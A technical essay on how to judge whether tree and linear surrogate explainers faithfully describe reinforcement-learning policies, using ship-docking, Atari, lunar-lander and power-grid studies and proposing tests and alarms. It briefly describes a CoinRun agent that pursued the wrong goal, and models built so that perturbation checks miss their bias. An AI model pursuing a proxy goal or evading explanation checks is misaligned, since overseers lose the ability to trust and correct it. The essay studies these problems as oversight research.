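The table shows the mean absolute error of four docking trees. The 681-leaf tree is from the first study by Gjærum and colleagues, and the other three are from the second. "Ordered" trees split on position first. The percentages are errors divided by each command's range, calculated here from the values in kilonewtons and degrees.

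| Command | 681 leaves | 467 leaves | 100 leaves, ordered | 312 leaves, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force, first stern thruster | 15.8 kN (9.3%) | 11.9 kN (7.0%) | 4.6 kN (2.7%) | 3.6 kN (2.1%) |
| Force, second stern thruster | 14.2 kN (8.4%) | 9.0 kN (5.3%) | 4.0 kN (2.4%) | 3.3 kN (2.0%) |
| Angle, first stern thruster | 16.6° (9.2%) | 7.9° (4.4%) | 3.4° (1.9%) | 2.5° (1.4%) |
| Angle, second stern thruster | 13.8° (7.6%) | 14.1° (7.8%) | 4.8° (2.7%) | 3.7° (2.0%) |
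| Force, bow thruster | 9.1 kN (9.1%) | 3.8 kN (3.8%) | 1.8 kN (1.8%) | 1.3 kN (1.3%) |

A few of the published percentages differ slightly from these. The largest difference is for the second angle of the 312-leaf tree. The paper gives 2.15 per cent, apparently from dividing by the forces' range of 170 instead of the angles' range of 180.

The 100-leaf tree has less than half the error of the 467-leaf tree on every command. The comparison with the 681-leaf tree is less direct because its figures come from a separate set of 1,000 episodes with random starting points.

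The choice of episodes can greatly change such an average. The first tree's test episodes ended at step 800 because the tree matches the network well once the ship is at the berth. Suppose a tree's error is 9 per cent up to step 800 and 1 per cent afterwards. If the episodes ran for the full 2,500 steps, the average would fall to about 3.6 per cent, but the tree would explain the docking no better.

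The first tree's largest errors usually came early in the episode, while the ship was still far from the harbour. Its commands followed the general trend of the network's commands but fluctuated around it. This is somewhat surprising, since the complicated manoeuvres happen near the quay. A crew might tolerate such errors in open water, but they couldn't tell from the average error that most of them occur there.

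An average also doesn't show how uneven the errors are. For the first stern thruster's force, the 312-leaf tree has a mean absolute error of 3.55 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 7.78. Normally distributed errors centred on zero with that standard deviation would have a mean absolute error of about 6.2. The actual mean is much lower, so most errors must be small and a minority large. For example, a tree would produce nearly the same two figures if it were exactly right in 79 per cent of states and wrong by 17 kilonewtons in the rest, too high as often as too low.

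The larger errors were also harder to remove. Increasing the tree from 100 to 312 leaves reduced the mean error of the second angle from 4.8 to 3.7 degrees, but the standard deviation of the error only fell from 8.04 to 8.03. The extra leaves seem to have reduced errors in states where the smaller tree already matched the policy fairly well.

### The combined push on the ship

An error in a command affects the ship only if it changes the forces on the hull. A stern thruster with force f and angle α pushes the ship forward by f cos α and sideways by f sin α. If the tree gets the angle of an idle thruster wrong by 90 degrees, both pushes are still zero, but the mistake appears in the table as an error of half the range. If the thruster is pushing straight ahead with 80 kilonewtons, an angle error of only 20 degrees adds a sideways push of 27 kilonewtons.

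Different commands can also have the same effect. Suppose the network runs both stern thrusters at 50 kilonewtons and turns them 30 degrees in opposite directions. The sideways pushes cancel out, leaving a forward push of 86.6 kilonewtons. A tree that ran both thrusters straight ahead at 43.3 kilonewtons would move the ship the same way, even though each angle would differ from the network's by 30 degrees and each force by 6.7 kilonewtons. But small errors can add up if several thrusters are wrong in the same direction.

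Gjærum and colleagues therefore also calculated the total forward push, sideways push and turning force that each model's commands would produce. They plotted these for two episodes in which the network controlled the ship, and described the two models' behaviour as very similar, apart from jumps when the tree switched between leaves. An average error over all the test episodes would have been stronger evidence than plots of two episodes.

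Whether to judge an explainer by its individual commands or by their combined effect depends on what it explains. The seafarer's display shows the total forces, so an error that leaves those unchanged does little harm there. A developer investigating one thruster needs that thruster's command to match. In the two-thruster example, the tree's attributions for the angles would give reasons for pointing the thrusters straight ahead, which the network did not do.

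### Letting the tree steer

When the 681-leaf tree steered the ship, it crashed about 3 per cent more often than the network. Gjærum and colleagues do not make clear whether this means three more crashes per 100 dockings or a 3 per cent relative increase. They counted any contact with an obstacle as a crash, including gentle bumps that would be acceptable in a real harbour.

Two models with similar crash rates can still behave differently. Each could crash in 10 per cent of dockings, but from entirely different starting points. Gjærum and colleagues also compared individual episodes and found that the tree and the network differed most when the network crashed. The tree's explanations are therefore least reliable for the episodes that matter most to anyone using it to investigate accidents. Comparing crash rates could not have revealed this problem, because an episode in which both models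 crash adds nothing to the difference between their rates.

Comparing paths gives more detail. In the second study, Gjærum and colleagues plotted the routes the ship took under the network and under each of three trees, from the same starting points. In one difficult docking, the ship had to reverse and then straighten its heading while controlling its forward and sideways movement. According to the text, both ordered trees completed this docking and the 467-leaf tree hit the harbour, but the figure's caption lists all three trees as failures. The tables of command errors are better evidence than these few plots.

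Comparing paths can also make an explainer seem less faithful to the policy than it is. If the tree steers slightly to the left at a point where both sides are safe, the two ships will soon be in different places and need different commands. Gjærum and colleagues observe that the output error will be high in such cases, even if both ships reach the berth. But comparing the two runs at step 300, for example, means comparing commands for different states. The relevant test for an explainer is to give the tree the network's state at step 300. The tree might then compute almost the same command as the network.

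### When agreement and return point in different directions

A surrogate can match a policy in most states and still do the task badly, because agreement counts every state equally, while some states affect the reward more than others. If a surrogate agrees with a lunar lander's policy in 995 of 1,000 steps but fires the wrong engine in the last five, the agreement is 99.5 per cent, but the craft may crash. A surrogate can also disagree with the policy often and earn a higher return, for example by landing promptly when the policy wastes fuel by hovering.

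In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) report results for two Atari games in which an explainer's agreement with the policy was a poor guide to how well it played. In MsPacman, a logistic regression, which calculates a probability for each action from weighted sums of the features, agreed with a PPO policy in 82.9 per cent of states but played poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree agreed with its policy in only 54.7 per cent of states but played better than the policy did. A display based on that tree would explain an action the policy did not choose in about 45 per cent of states.

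As in the original SILVER, Qian and Zhao fitted these surrogates only to boundary states, one for each pair of actions, but they took the labels from the policy. This gave just 36 examples for MsPacman's 9 actions and 153 for RoadRunner's 18. Such a small and unusual sample could explain the low agreement in RoadRunner, but not why a surrogate with low agreement played better than the policy.

Higher agreement still did not guarantee a higher return when Qian and colleagues fitted their ReShap surrogates to every state the policies visited. They tested policies trained with PPO, the related A2C, and DQN, which learns Q-values. On the lunar lander, the decision tree agreed with the DQN policy in 78 per cent of states and the logistic regression in 73 per cent. Yet the tree earned less than half the policy's return, while the logistic regression earned almost twice that return.

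The table shows each lunar lander surrogate's return as a percentage of the policy's.

| Policy trained with | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 82% | 99% | −258% |
| A2C | 55% | 45% | −599% |
| DQN | 46% | 198% | −1,471% |

In both Atari games, the trees' returns were close to those of the PPO and DQN policies. The logistic regressions earned between 74 and 107 per cent of the policies' returns, while the linear regressions did worse in MsPacman and earned almost nothing in RoadRunner.

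Percentages of return can mislead when returns can be negative, as on the lunar lander. If a policy averages 50 points and its surrogate 100, the surrogate earns 200 per cent of the policy's return. Adding 200 points to every episode would lower that figure to 120 per cent without changing which controller flew better. The very large negative percentages for linear regression may therefore partly reflect a policy whose return was close to zero.

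ReShap looks like a reworked version of the earlier paper's project with a different way of choosing the training data, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings. The two papers share two authors, long passages of text, both Atari games and the same three training algorithms. ReShap's questionnaire for human participants uses features from the decision tree in the earlier paper, but ReShap does not cite that paper. The policies' behaviour also changed between the papers. The A2C surrogates for RoadRunner chose among several actions in the first paper, but in ReShap the A2C policy always took the same action. Differences between the two sets of results therefore can't be attributed to the sampling alone.

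Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) independently found the same pattern in a study of electricity networks. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, they trained a PPO policy to prevent overloads in a simulated grid by changing how lines, generators and consumers connect at each substation. The policy could choose among 219 actions. They then fitted a 100-leaf decision tree and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees. They collected the data only from moments when at least one line was carrying more than 85 per cent of its limit.

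| Model | Agreement with the policy | Mean return | Episodes that lasted the full three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy | – | 4,530 | 37 of 100 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 of 100 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 of 100 |
| Doing nothing | – | 1,821 | 3 of 100 |

The forest agreed with the policy much less often than the tree did, but the two earned nearly identical returns, both higher than the policy's. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the surrogates did better partly because the policy sometimes picked a lower-ranked action at random, whereas the surrogates always made the same choice in the same state. They measured agreement with the policy's top-ranked action, which may not be the action the policy took when earning its return. Having the policy always take its top-ranked action would show how much of the improvement came from removing the randomness.

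Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for a surrogate that will replace the policy. For an explainer, fidelity should come first, and a return far above the policy's is a warning. If a logistic regression flies the lander twice as well as the policy does, it must be acting differently, so its equations explain the policy's behavior poorly.

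### Scores that a constant answer could reach

Even on the right states, high agreement may mean little if the policy usually takes the same action. Suppose a ship's policy holds its course in 90 per cent of steps and turns in the other 10 per cent. A model that always predicts "hold" agrees with the policy 90 per cent of the time, but it doesn't use the state and can't explain any of the turns.

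*Balanced agreement* corrects for this by averaging the agreement rates for each action the policy takes. The model that always outputs "hold" matches the policy on every holding step and no turning steps, so its balanced agreement is 50 per cent. An explainer that matches the policy on 85 per cent of holding steps and 80 per cent of turning steps has a lower ordinary agreement than the constant model, at 84.5 per cent, but a higher balanced agreement, at 82.5 per cent.

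Balanced agreement weights every action equally, so a few chance errors on rare actions could change the score noticeably. The grid policy used 149 different actions in the recorded states, and two of them dominated. An action that appears five times would affect the score as much as one that appears 2,700 times.

Balancing averages agreement across the actions a policy takes, so it doesn't help when the policy takes only one. In ReShap, two Atari policies trained with A2C each chose a single action every time, 173,506 times in MsPacman and 278,159 times in RoadRunner. A tree with a single leaf has 100 per cent agreement with each policy, balanced or not. Comparing the tree with a constant model reveals the problem, because the constant model also scores 100 per cent.

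Dmitruka and Freivalds give no such baseline for the grid policy, but their figures allow an estimate. One leaf of their tree covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always chooses action 147, which changes the connections at one substation. If the test states are distributed among the leaves in the same way, the other 99 leaves cover 10.4 per cent of them and can supply at most 10.4 points of the tree's 78.3 per cent agreement with the policy. At least 67.9 points must therefore come from states in which the policy also preferred action 147.

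A model that always chose action 147 would therefore agree with the policy in at least 67.9 per cent of states, only about 10 points below the tree and higher than the forest's 63.3 per cent. Dmitruka and Freivalds also report that the tree's choice was among the policy's three highest-ranked actions in 99.9 per cent of states. A near-perfect score on this measure is not hard to reach, because the tree mostly chooses between the two actions that the policy uses most. The measure is also of little use for an explainer, which has to explain the action the policy took rather than its second or third choice.

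Errors in continuous commands also need a baseline. An error of 1.3 per cent of the bow thruster's range is 1.3 kilonewtons. That would be an excellent match if the network's force varied between −50 and 50 kilonewtons during most dockings, but if the force usually stayed within 2 kilonewtons of zero, a model that always output zero could do about as well. The docking tables compare the trees only with one another, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

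### What to measure and report

An engineer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the test before building the explainer:

1. **Use whole episodes that played no part in fitting or choosing the explainer.** The policy should control the system throughout. The report should say how the episodes start and when they stop. To get a realistic margin of error, the engineer can repeatedly draw episodes at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score each time.

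2. **Compare the explainer with something trivial.** For discrete actions, this is a model that always chooses the policy's most common action. For continuous commands, it is one that always gives the average command. A single linear equation is a useful second baseline. If the constant model's mean error is 14 kilonewtons and the tree's is 3.5, the tree has removed 75 per cent of the error.

3. **Break the results down by region and by action.** A docking report might separate open water, the last 30 metres and the time after arrival, and give the number of states in each. For forces, it should also show how often the explainer gets the direction wrong. A difference between 60 and 66 kilonewtons hardly affects an explanation, but a difference between −3 and 3 reverses it.

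4. **Show the worst cases.** The report can give the error that the explainer exceeds in 1 per cent of steps and the longest unbroken stretch of large errors. Forty bad explanations in a row are more likely to mislead a crew than forty scattered across a docking. The 1 per cent level is also a starting point for a live alarm, although it would be exceeded about eight times in an 800-step docking, which may be too often. If the surrogate might take control, the report should include its most dangerous moments as well as its return. In one grid scenario, Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line to more than 1.2 times its limit.

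5. **Repeat the work with several random seeds.** Rebuilding the explainer for the same policy shows whether a good score was luck. Retraining the policy as well shows whether the method works beyond one network. The ORCAID study did both. The report should give the spread of the scores as well as the average. If the engineer keeps only the best explainer, they should choose it on separate validation episodes, because the best of ten scores on the test set will usually be too optimistic.

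## Checking explanations in situations outside the sampled states

Held-out episodes test an explainer on dockings much like the ones it learned from, but a crew is more likely to want an explanation when something unusual happens. Milani and colleagues point out that a surrogate learns only from the states and actions in the recorded runs, so it may not be robust to new situations. A linear model tree also doesn't indicate when a situation is new. Every possible state leads to some leaf, and the leaf's equations produce a complete set of attributions even if no training state was close to it.

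### Four kinds of change

A state can be new to the explainer but familiar to the policy. The docking policy trained for about 6 million steps, while 800 episodes cut off at step 800 contain only 640,000. The network's command in such a state may be sensible, but the tree has to extend an equation beyond the data used to fit it. The network's output layer keeps every command within a fixed range, so a stern thruster never receives a command above 100 kilonewtons. The tree's equations have no such limit unless engineers add one. An equation of 0.5 kilonewtons per metre might fit well between 50 and 150 metres from the berth, but at 350 metres it gives 175 kilonewtons. A command outside the thruster's range proves that the equation is wrong there, but many wrong commands fall inside the range.

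A state can also be new to both models, for example if the ship starts much faster than it ever did in training. Neither model was trained on such states, so their commands may agree only by coincidence. An accurate explanation would be especially valuable here, because it could show a developer why the policy is choosing a bad command.

The ship or its sensors can change while both models stay the same. If a thruster loses half its power, the network still computes the same command for the same state, so the tree matches it there as well as it did before. But the ship now drifts into different states, and features that used to change together may no longer do so. If a faulty sensor adds 20 metres to the distance from the berth, both models receive the same wrong number and may agree closely. The display might then attribute a forward push to a distance of 60 metres, which accurately describes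 the policy's decision even though the ship is only 40 metres away.

Finally, engineers may have updated the policy since they built the explainer. The new policy can give different commands even in ordinary states, and it may also visit different states. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes a similar problem in which a model of a heated fluid, trained on random actions, could not predict the flow patterns that appeared once the controlling policy improved. That model imitated the environment rather than a policy, so the result only hints at what could happen to an explainer.

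*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: the starting states, the observations, the policy's implementation, the environment's dynamics, and the reward. It does not automatically count ordinary retraining among these changes. The reward matters little for an explainer because a finished policy does not use it to compute actions.

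Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods depended on which component changed, both in published benchmarks and in their own small grid-world experiments. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the observations or in the implementation of the policy. They studied agents' performance, but the same caution makes sense for explainers. An engineer who has tested a docking tree from new starting positions still knows very little about how it will behave when a sensor fails.

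### The right command for the wrong reason

Suppose that in every sampled state, a ship's speed is 0.1 times its distance from the berth. The policy's command is 2 times the speed, and the explainer's command is 0.2 times the distance.

| Distance | Speed | Policy's command | Explainer's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

The explainer's commands match the policy's exactly in the first two rows, which follow the pattern in the sample, although the explainer attributes the policy's commands to a feature that the policy doesn't use. The last row breaks the pattern, and there the explainer's command differs from the policy's.

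More data of the same kind would not help, because any equation of the form a × distance + b × speed fits the sample perfectly as long as a + 0.1b = 0.2. One such equation is 0.4 × distance − 2 × speed. At a distance of 50 and a speed of 5, it gives the correct command, 20 − 10 = 10. But the display would show speed lowering the command, even though in the policy speed raises it and nothing else affects it.

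Real features are rarely linked so tightly. If the speed varied by up to 0.2 on either side of the pattern, the explainer's error would be at most 0.4, or 4 per cent of a command of 10. Least squares could then find the right equation, but simplifying that equation later could make it wrong. For example, when Lopez-Miguel and colleagues prune ORCAID's equations, they could remove the feature the policy uses, because a closely linked one can replace it.

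Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give a similar but more worrying example. The correct answer depends on one feature, the model uses a second feature that always changes with the first, and the explanation credits the first. The explanation reproduces every prediction but makes the model appear to have learned the right rule. Someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model would work in another hospital, where the two features might not be linked.

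### When the docking policy failed

The most direct evidence from reinforcement learning comes from the first docking tree, whose routes differed most from the network's when the network crashed. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that the tree may have had too little data from the area where the network crashed, that the area may have been too complicated for a tree of that size, or that the network may never have found a proper strategy there.

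The researchers did not test which cause was responsible, although the results of such a test would differ for each. If there were too little data from the area, the tree would match the network on training states there but not on new ones, and more data would help. If the tree were too small, it would match poorly on both, and more leaves would help. If the network had no proper strategy there, its commands might change erratically between similar states. A better tree would describe those commands more accurately, but someone would still have to retrain the network or accept that no controller could dock from the area. A shortage of data would be slightly surprising, because the researchers had deliberately added samples from episodes in which earlier trees crashed, although those crashes may have happened elsewhere.

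The comparison of routes also leaves some doubt about how inaccurate the explanations were, because ships on different routes need different commands anyway. The published error figures for this tree combine all 1,000 test episodes. An engineer could measure the problem directly by running the tree on the states from the network's failed episodes and reporting those errors separately.

### Simplified models outside their sample

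A limited search found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how a surrogate's match to a reinforcement learning policy changes under a deliberate distribution shift. Saulières's survey covers papers only up to 2024, so it can't show whether such measurements exist. Al-Tamari and Kadour compared their tree with the network on recorded states, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report ORCAID's error on test data. Most evidence about shifts so far comes from other kinds of machine learning.

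In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied small Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. One task was to predict closing brackets in long sequences. The training sequences contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The researchers compressed the internal signals the network uses to find the matching opening bracket, in some cases to four dimensions.

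The compressed network matched the original's predictions nearly 100 per cent of the time on sequences with familiar structures, but deviated considerably on sequences with new structures, where the original was still almost perfectly accurate. Anyone who had studied the compressed version would have underestimated how well the original handled new structures.

Another simplification had the opposite effect, making the original network look more capable than it was. It made the network use only the highest-scoring earlier bracket instead of a weighted mixture of several. The simplified network closely matched the original except when the nesting was deeper than in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

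Friedman and colleagues also trained networks on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was largest when the network had to copy something exactly from earlier in the code, such as a name. With one component simplified, the two versions agreed on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language.

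This may happen because the compression keeps the strongest signals, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and loses weaker ones that matter mainly in new situations. A docking tree might likewise miss a feature that matters only in rare manoeuvres. The analogy is loose, because Friedman and colleagues changed parts of a network, while a docking tree is a separate model fitted to a network's commands. Their results are a good reason to test an explainer outside its sample, but they don't indicate how large its errors will be.

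### Fitting an explainer to withstand change

Lakkaraju and her co-authors tried to prevent such failures during fitting. Their method, ROPE, does not simply minimise the mismatch on the recorded data. For each recorded input x, it considers a set of small changes δ, finds the one that makes the explainer E and the original model B differ most, and minimises the average of these worst cases:

average over x of the largest ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

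Here ℓ is the mismatch between the two outputs. The user limits how much each feature can change and how much all features can change in total.

In the ship example, suppose the changes to distance and speed can add up to at most 1. The explainer 0.2 × distance does worst when speed alone changes by 1, because the policy's command then changes by 2 and the explainer's stays the same. Its score is therefore 2. The equation with the wrong sign for speed scores 4, and 2 × speed scores 0. All three fit the original sample equally well, but ROPE would choose 2 × speed, the correct equation.

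Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that if the average worst-case mismatch is at most ε, then changing any one feature by an allowed amount changes the two models' outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. The bound is 2ε because the models can differ from each other by up to ε on average both before and after the change.

They tested the method on predictions of whether released defendants would commit new crimes, whether students would graduate on time, and whether patients had diabetes. For each task, they built explanations of a neural network using people from one state, school district or county, and tested them on people from another. The table shows the percentage of the network's predictions that each explanation matched, in the original place and then in the new one. MUSE fits a set of rules to the original data. LIME fits simple linear models around individual cases,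 and the researchers combined several LIME or SHAP explanations to cover the whole dataset.

| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75 → 59 | 66 → 51 | 79 → 61 |
| LIME | 79 → 64 | 68 → 57 | 81 → 69 |
| SHAP | 76 → 66 | 67 → 59 | 83 → 68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 61 → 59 | 57 → 57 | 70 → 68 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 82 → 77 | 73 → 71 | 84 → 78 |

MUSE lost the most, and is the closest of these methods to an ordinary docking tree because it relies entirely on the recorded data. The version of ROPE with several sets of rules matched best in both places. The single logistic regression lost the least, but it matched poorly to begin with. On the new bail data it still did worse than LIME and SHAP, so a small drop doesn't by itself make an explainer good.

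In another experiment, the researchers explained simple models so that they could compare each explanation with the correct one. For a logistic regression trained on the bail data, the distance between ROPE's coefficients and the real ones was 2.69, compared with 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. Engineers could do the same for docking by fitting a tree to a hand-written controller and checking whether the attributions match the features that the controller uses. This would give them some evidence about the fitting method, but it wouldn't establish whether the explanations of their actual network are correct.

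All of these experiments used classifiers that make one prediction per person. A ship's policy, by contrast, affects which states come next, and its features are linked by geometry and physics. An explanation trained with ROPE could be fitted to match the policy in states that can never occur, so ROPE would need a set of changes designed for the ship.

### The agent that ignored the coin

A policy can itself rely on one of two features that occur together in training, and an observer can easily guess the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and an observer would have thought the agent was trying to get it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually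 ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had relied more on colour than on shape.

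Langosco and colleagues also examined the network that PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate future reward. In CoinRun, its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and they barely changed when the researchers removed the coin. But the policy moved the agent through the wall, away from where the estimates were highest. A developer who used these estimates to explain the policy's actions would therefore have got this behaviour wrong.

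Placing coins at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in a new one. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the goal's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its usual location. The amount of variation needed evidently depends on the task.

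These reinforcement learning experiments did not include a surrogate, but they show that ordinary episodes may not contain enough information to identify what a policy responds to. A tree fitted to the original CoinRun levels could have based its predictions on either the coin or the wall and been equally accurate. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the possible explanations by creating situations in which they predicted different behaviour, and engineers can do the same with a docking simulator.

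### An alarm when the commands differ

Gjærum and colleagues proposed an alarm for when the two models' commands differ greatly, but they did not build or test it. Comparing the commands would take almost no computation.

Choosing the threshold is harder. The first docking tree usually made its largest errors far from the harbour, so a single threshold might set off alarms in open water, where there is plenty of room, and miss smaller but more serious differences beside the quay. Separate thresholds for different areas would help, as would comparing the total forces on the ship instead of the separate commands. Requiring the difference to last for ten steps would prevent alarms caused by brief jumps between leaves, but a ship moving half a metre per step would travel 5 metres before the alarm sounded.

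False alarms could still outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 in 1,000 dockings run into serious trouble, and the alarm sounds in 9 of those and in 5 per cent of the rest. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of all alarms would be real. The docking results show that the models differed most when the network crashed, but they don't include the rates needed to calculate how many alarms would be real.

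An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. The tree may be extending an equation too far while the network docks the ship correctly, or the network may be about to steer the ship into the quay. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source of change from observed data to future research. A warning that the explanation may be unreliable would therefore be more accurate than a warning that the ship is in danger.

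The alarm's main weakness is that it can't detect an explanation that gives the right command for the wrong reason. At a distance of 50 and a speed of 5, the commands in the earlier example are identical, so no threshold could catch the mistake. The alarm can also miss a sensor fault, because both models receive the same wrong reading.

A simpler check can detect an outdated explainer. Engineers can record which version of the network each tree was fitted to, and the software can hide the explanations if a different version is running. This takes almost no effort and gives a false alarm only when an update leaves the commands unchanged. Engineers should also record new episodes after an update, because a tree that still matches the new network on the old states may not match it on the states the ship now visits.

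### Distance from the training samples

Software can also check whether the current state resembles the training samples in the leaf that provides the explanation. The simplest method is to store the lowest and highest value of each feature in each leaf and flag any state outside those ranges. This catches a ship that is farther away or faster than any in the sample, but not an unusual combination of ordinary values. For example, a distance of 20 and a speed of 5 could each be within range even if they never occurred together in the sample.

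A standard statistical measure takes these combinations into account:

squared distance = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the current state, μ is the average state in the leaf, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose a ship at a distance of 20 should be moving at about 2 according to the pattern in the sample, and speeds usually stay within about 0.1 of that pattern. A speed of 5 is then about 30 times the usual variation away, so the measure is very large. If the features are perfectly linked, Σ has no inverse, so engineers have to add a small amount of artificial variation first.

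For eight features, each leaf needs 8 averages and 36 numbers for the covariance matrix. A tree with 312 leaves would store 13,728 extra numbers, nearly as many as its equations contain, but the calculation takes fewer than a hundred multiplications per step.

If the features in a leaf followed a normal distribution, about 1 per cent of ordinary states would have a squared distance above 20. Real samples are less regular. For example, a leaf might contain ships approaching from the left and from the right but none in between, and a state in that gap would still be close to the average. Measuring the distance to the nearest sample would reveal the gap, but it requires storing the samples and more computation.

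An explanation can be accurate even in an unfamiliar state. If the network's command changes linearly across open water, the leaf's equation may work well far beyond its samples. A state close to many samples can still have a bad explanation if the network's behaviour changes sharply there, or if the tree uses the wrong one of two correlated features. The check also can't detect an updated policy, because the states may look the same as before.

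Engineers need a record of the states the policy was trained on to tell whether a state is new to the policy too. If the state is far from the tree's samples but common in that record, they can probably fix the problem by giving the tree more data. If it's missing from both, they have reason to test the policy itself. A summary of the training states is enough, but someone has to save it during training.

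### Changing a feature and running a copy of the policy

The most direct way to check a stated reason is to change the feature it cites and see whether the policy's command changes. The software runs this test on a second copy of the network, so the altered state never affects the thrusters.

At a distance of 50 and a speed of 5, the explainer in the example attributes the whole command to distance. Reducing only the distance, to 40, lowers the explainer's command from 10 to 8, but the copy of the policy still gives 10. Reducing only the speed, to 4, lowers the copy's command to 8 and leaves the explainer's at 10. These two runs of the copy are enough to show that the explanation is wrong, which neither of the other checks could detect.

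In general, the software compares how the two models respond to the same change:

|(E(x + c) − E(x)) − (π(x + c) − π(x))|

Here E is the explainer, π is the policy, and c changes a single feature. A large value means the explanation overstates, understates or reverses the feature's effect. Raising and lowering all eight docking features takes 16 runs of the network, or about 2.6 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in a few milliseconds. Checking only the two features with the largest attributions takes four runs.

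The check can reject a reasonable explanation. If the network has set a thruster close to its limit of 100 kilonewtons, small changes to the state may have almost no effect, and every feature will appear unimportant. The altered state may also fall into another leaf, which makes the tree's output jump. Larger changes can help with the first problem but make the second more likely, so trying several sizes is safer.

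Changing one feature at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a policy brakes if the ship is close to either the berth or another obstacle. When the ship is close to both, the policy still brakes if only one of them is moved away, so neither seems to matter. Changing both distances together reveals their effect. Eight features form 28 pairs, which is manageable, but the number of combinations rises quickly when the check includes larger groups.

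The altered states may also be impossible, as some randomly sampled states are, and the network could respond to them arbitrarily. Gjærum and colleagues cite research showing that a model can be built so that explanation methods that alter its inputs fail to detect its bias. A docking network is unlikely to be built this way by accident, but a company buying one from an outside supplier might also want to include tests on real states.

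If the simulator recomputes the dependent features, the check avoids impossible states, but several features then change together and the check may no longer be able to separate their effects. Engineers can look for possible states where these features don't follow their usual pattern, such as when a ship passes a moored boat far from the ship's own berth. The distance to the nearest obstacle then changes without the usual change in the distance to the berth.

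If two features always vary together in every possible state, it makes no practical difference which one the policy uses, as long as the sensors work. But a faulty sensor can give the network a state that geometry rules out, such as an obstacle reading stuck at 150 metres while the ship approaches the quay. Testing the policy on impossible states is useful for finding out what it would do with a broken sensor. The results should go into a report on sensor faults, since they explain little about why the policy acted as it did in a normal docking.

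### Withholding an explanation

When a check fails, the display can leave out the attributions and show only the ship's state and the network's actual commands. This is usually better than showing reasons for a command that the network didn't give. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, and the checks reject 150, including 80 of the wrong ones. Of the 850 that remain, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 to about 2.4 per cent. The checks also reject 70 correct explanations. Rudin's objection that readers can't tell which explanations are wrong still applies to the remaining 20.

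Such figures can hide a serious weakness if the rejected explanations are concentrated in difficult situations. Based on the docking results, an explainer might provide explanations for hundreds of easy approaches and then provide none shortly before a crash. Engineers should therefore report how often explanations are missing in each area and in failed episodes, as well as how accurate the displayed explanations are.

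When the tree fails, the software may still be able to report how the network's own command changes when a copy of the network receives a different speed, provided the altered state is possible. This is narrower than a full set of attributions, but it doesn't depend on the tree being right. If the state is also new to the policy, the display should add that the network has had little training on similar states.

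The crew shouldn't automatically take over when an explanation is missing, because the network may be handling the situation well. To keep the display from flickering, the software could hide the attributions after several failed checks in a row and restore them only after a longer run of successful ones, although a few bad explanations would appear before it hid them.

Engineers can set these limits by causing each kind of change in a simulator. They might start the ship outside its usual area, add an error to a distance reading, halve the power of a thruster, or install a retrained network without replacing the tree. Some faults should be present from the start, and others should appear halfway through a docking. For each change, the engineers would record how many bad explanations the checks caught, how many good ones they rejected, and how long the first warning took to appear. The withheld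 explanations are also worth saving because the states that produced them are good candidates for the tree's next training set.

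## Testing whether the explanations help people

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still not help the person reading it. A seafarer may not have time to take it in, and a developer may learn nothing new from it. Researchers therefore need to test explanations with people, in a way that fits what those people need the explanations for.

In the most common test, people predict what the agent will do next. If the explanations have taught them how the agent works, they should do better than people who have only watched it. But someone with the wrong idea of how it works can still predict well in ordinary situations. Anyone who believed that the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the coin would have predicted its route correctly on every training level. The test therefore needs some situations in which the right and wrong ideas lead to different predictions.

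Developers mostly want to find faults, so researchers can plant a fault and count how many people find it and how many report faults that don't exist. For a seafarer, the important decision is whether to take over from the agent. A test of that decision has to count needless takeovers as well as prevented crashes, because someone who took over every time would prevent every avoidable crash.

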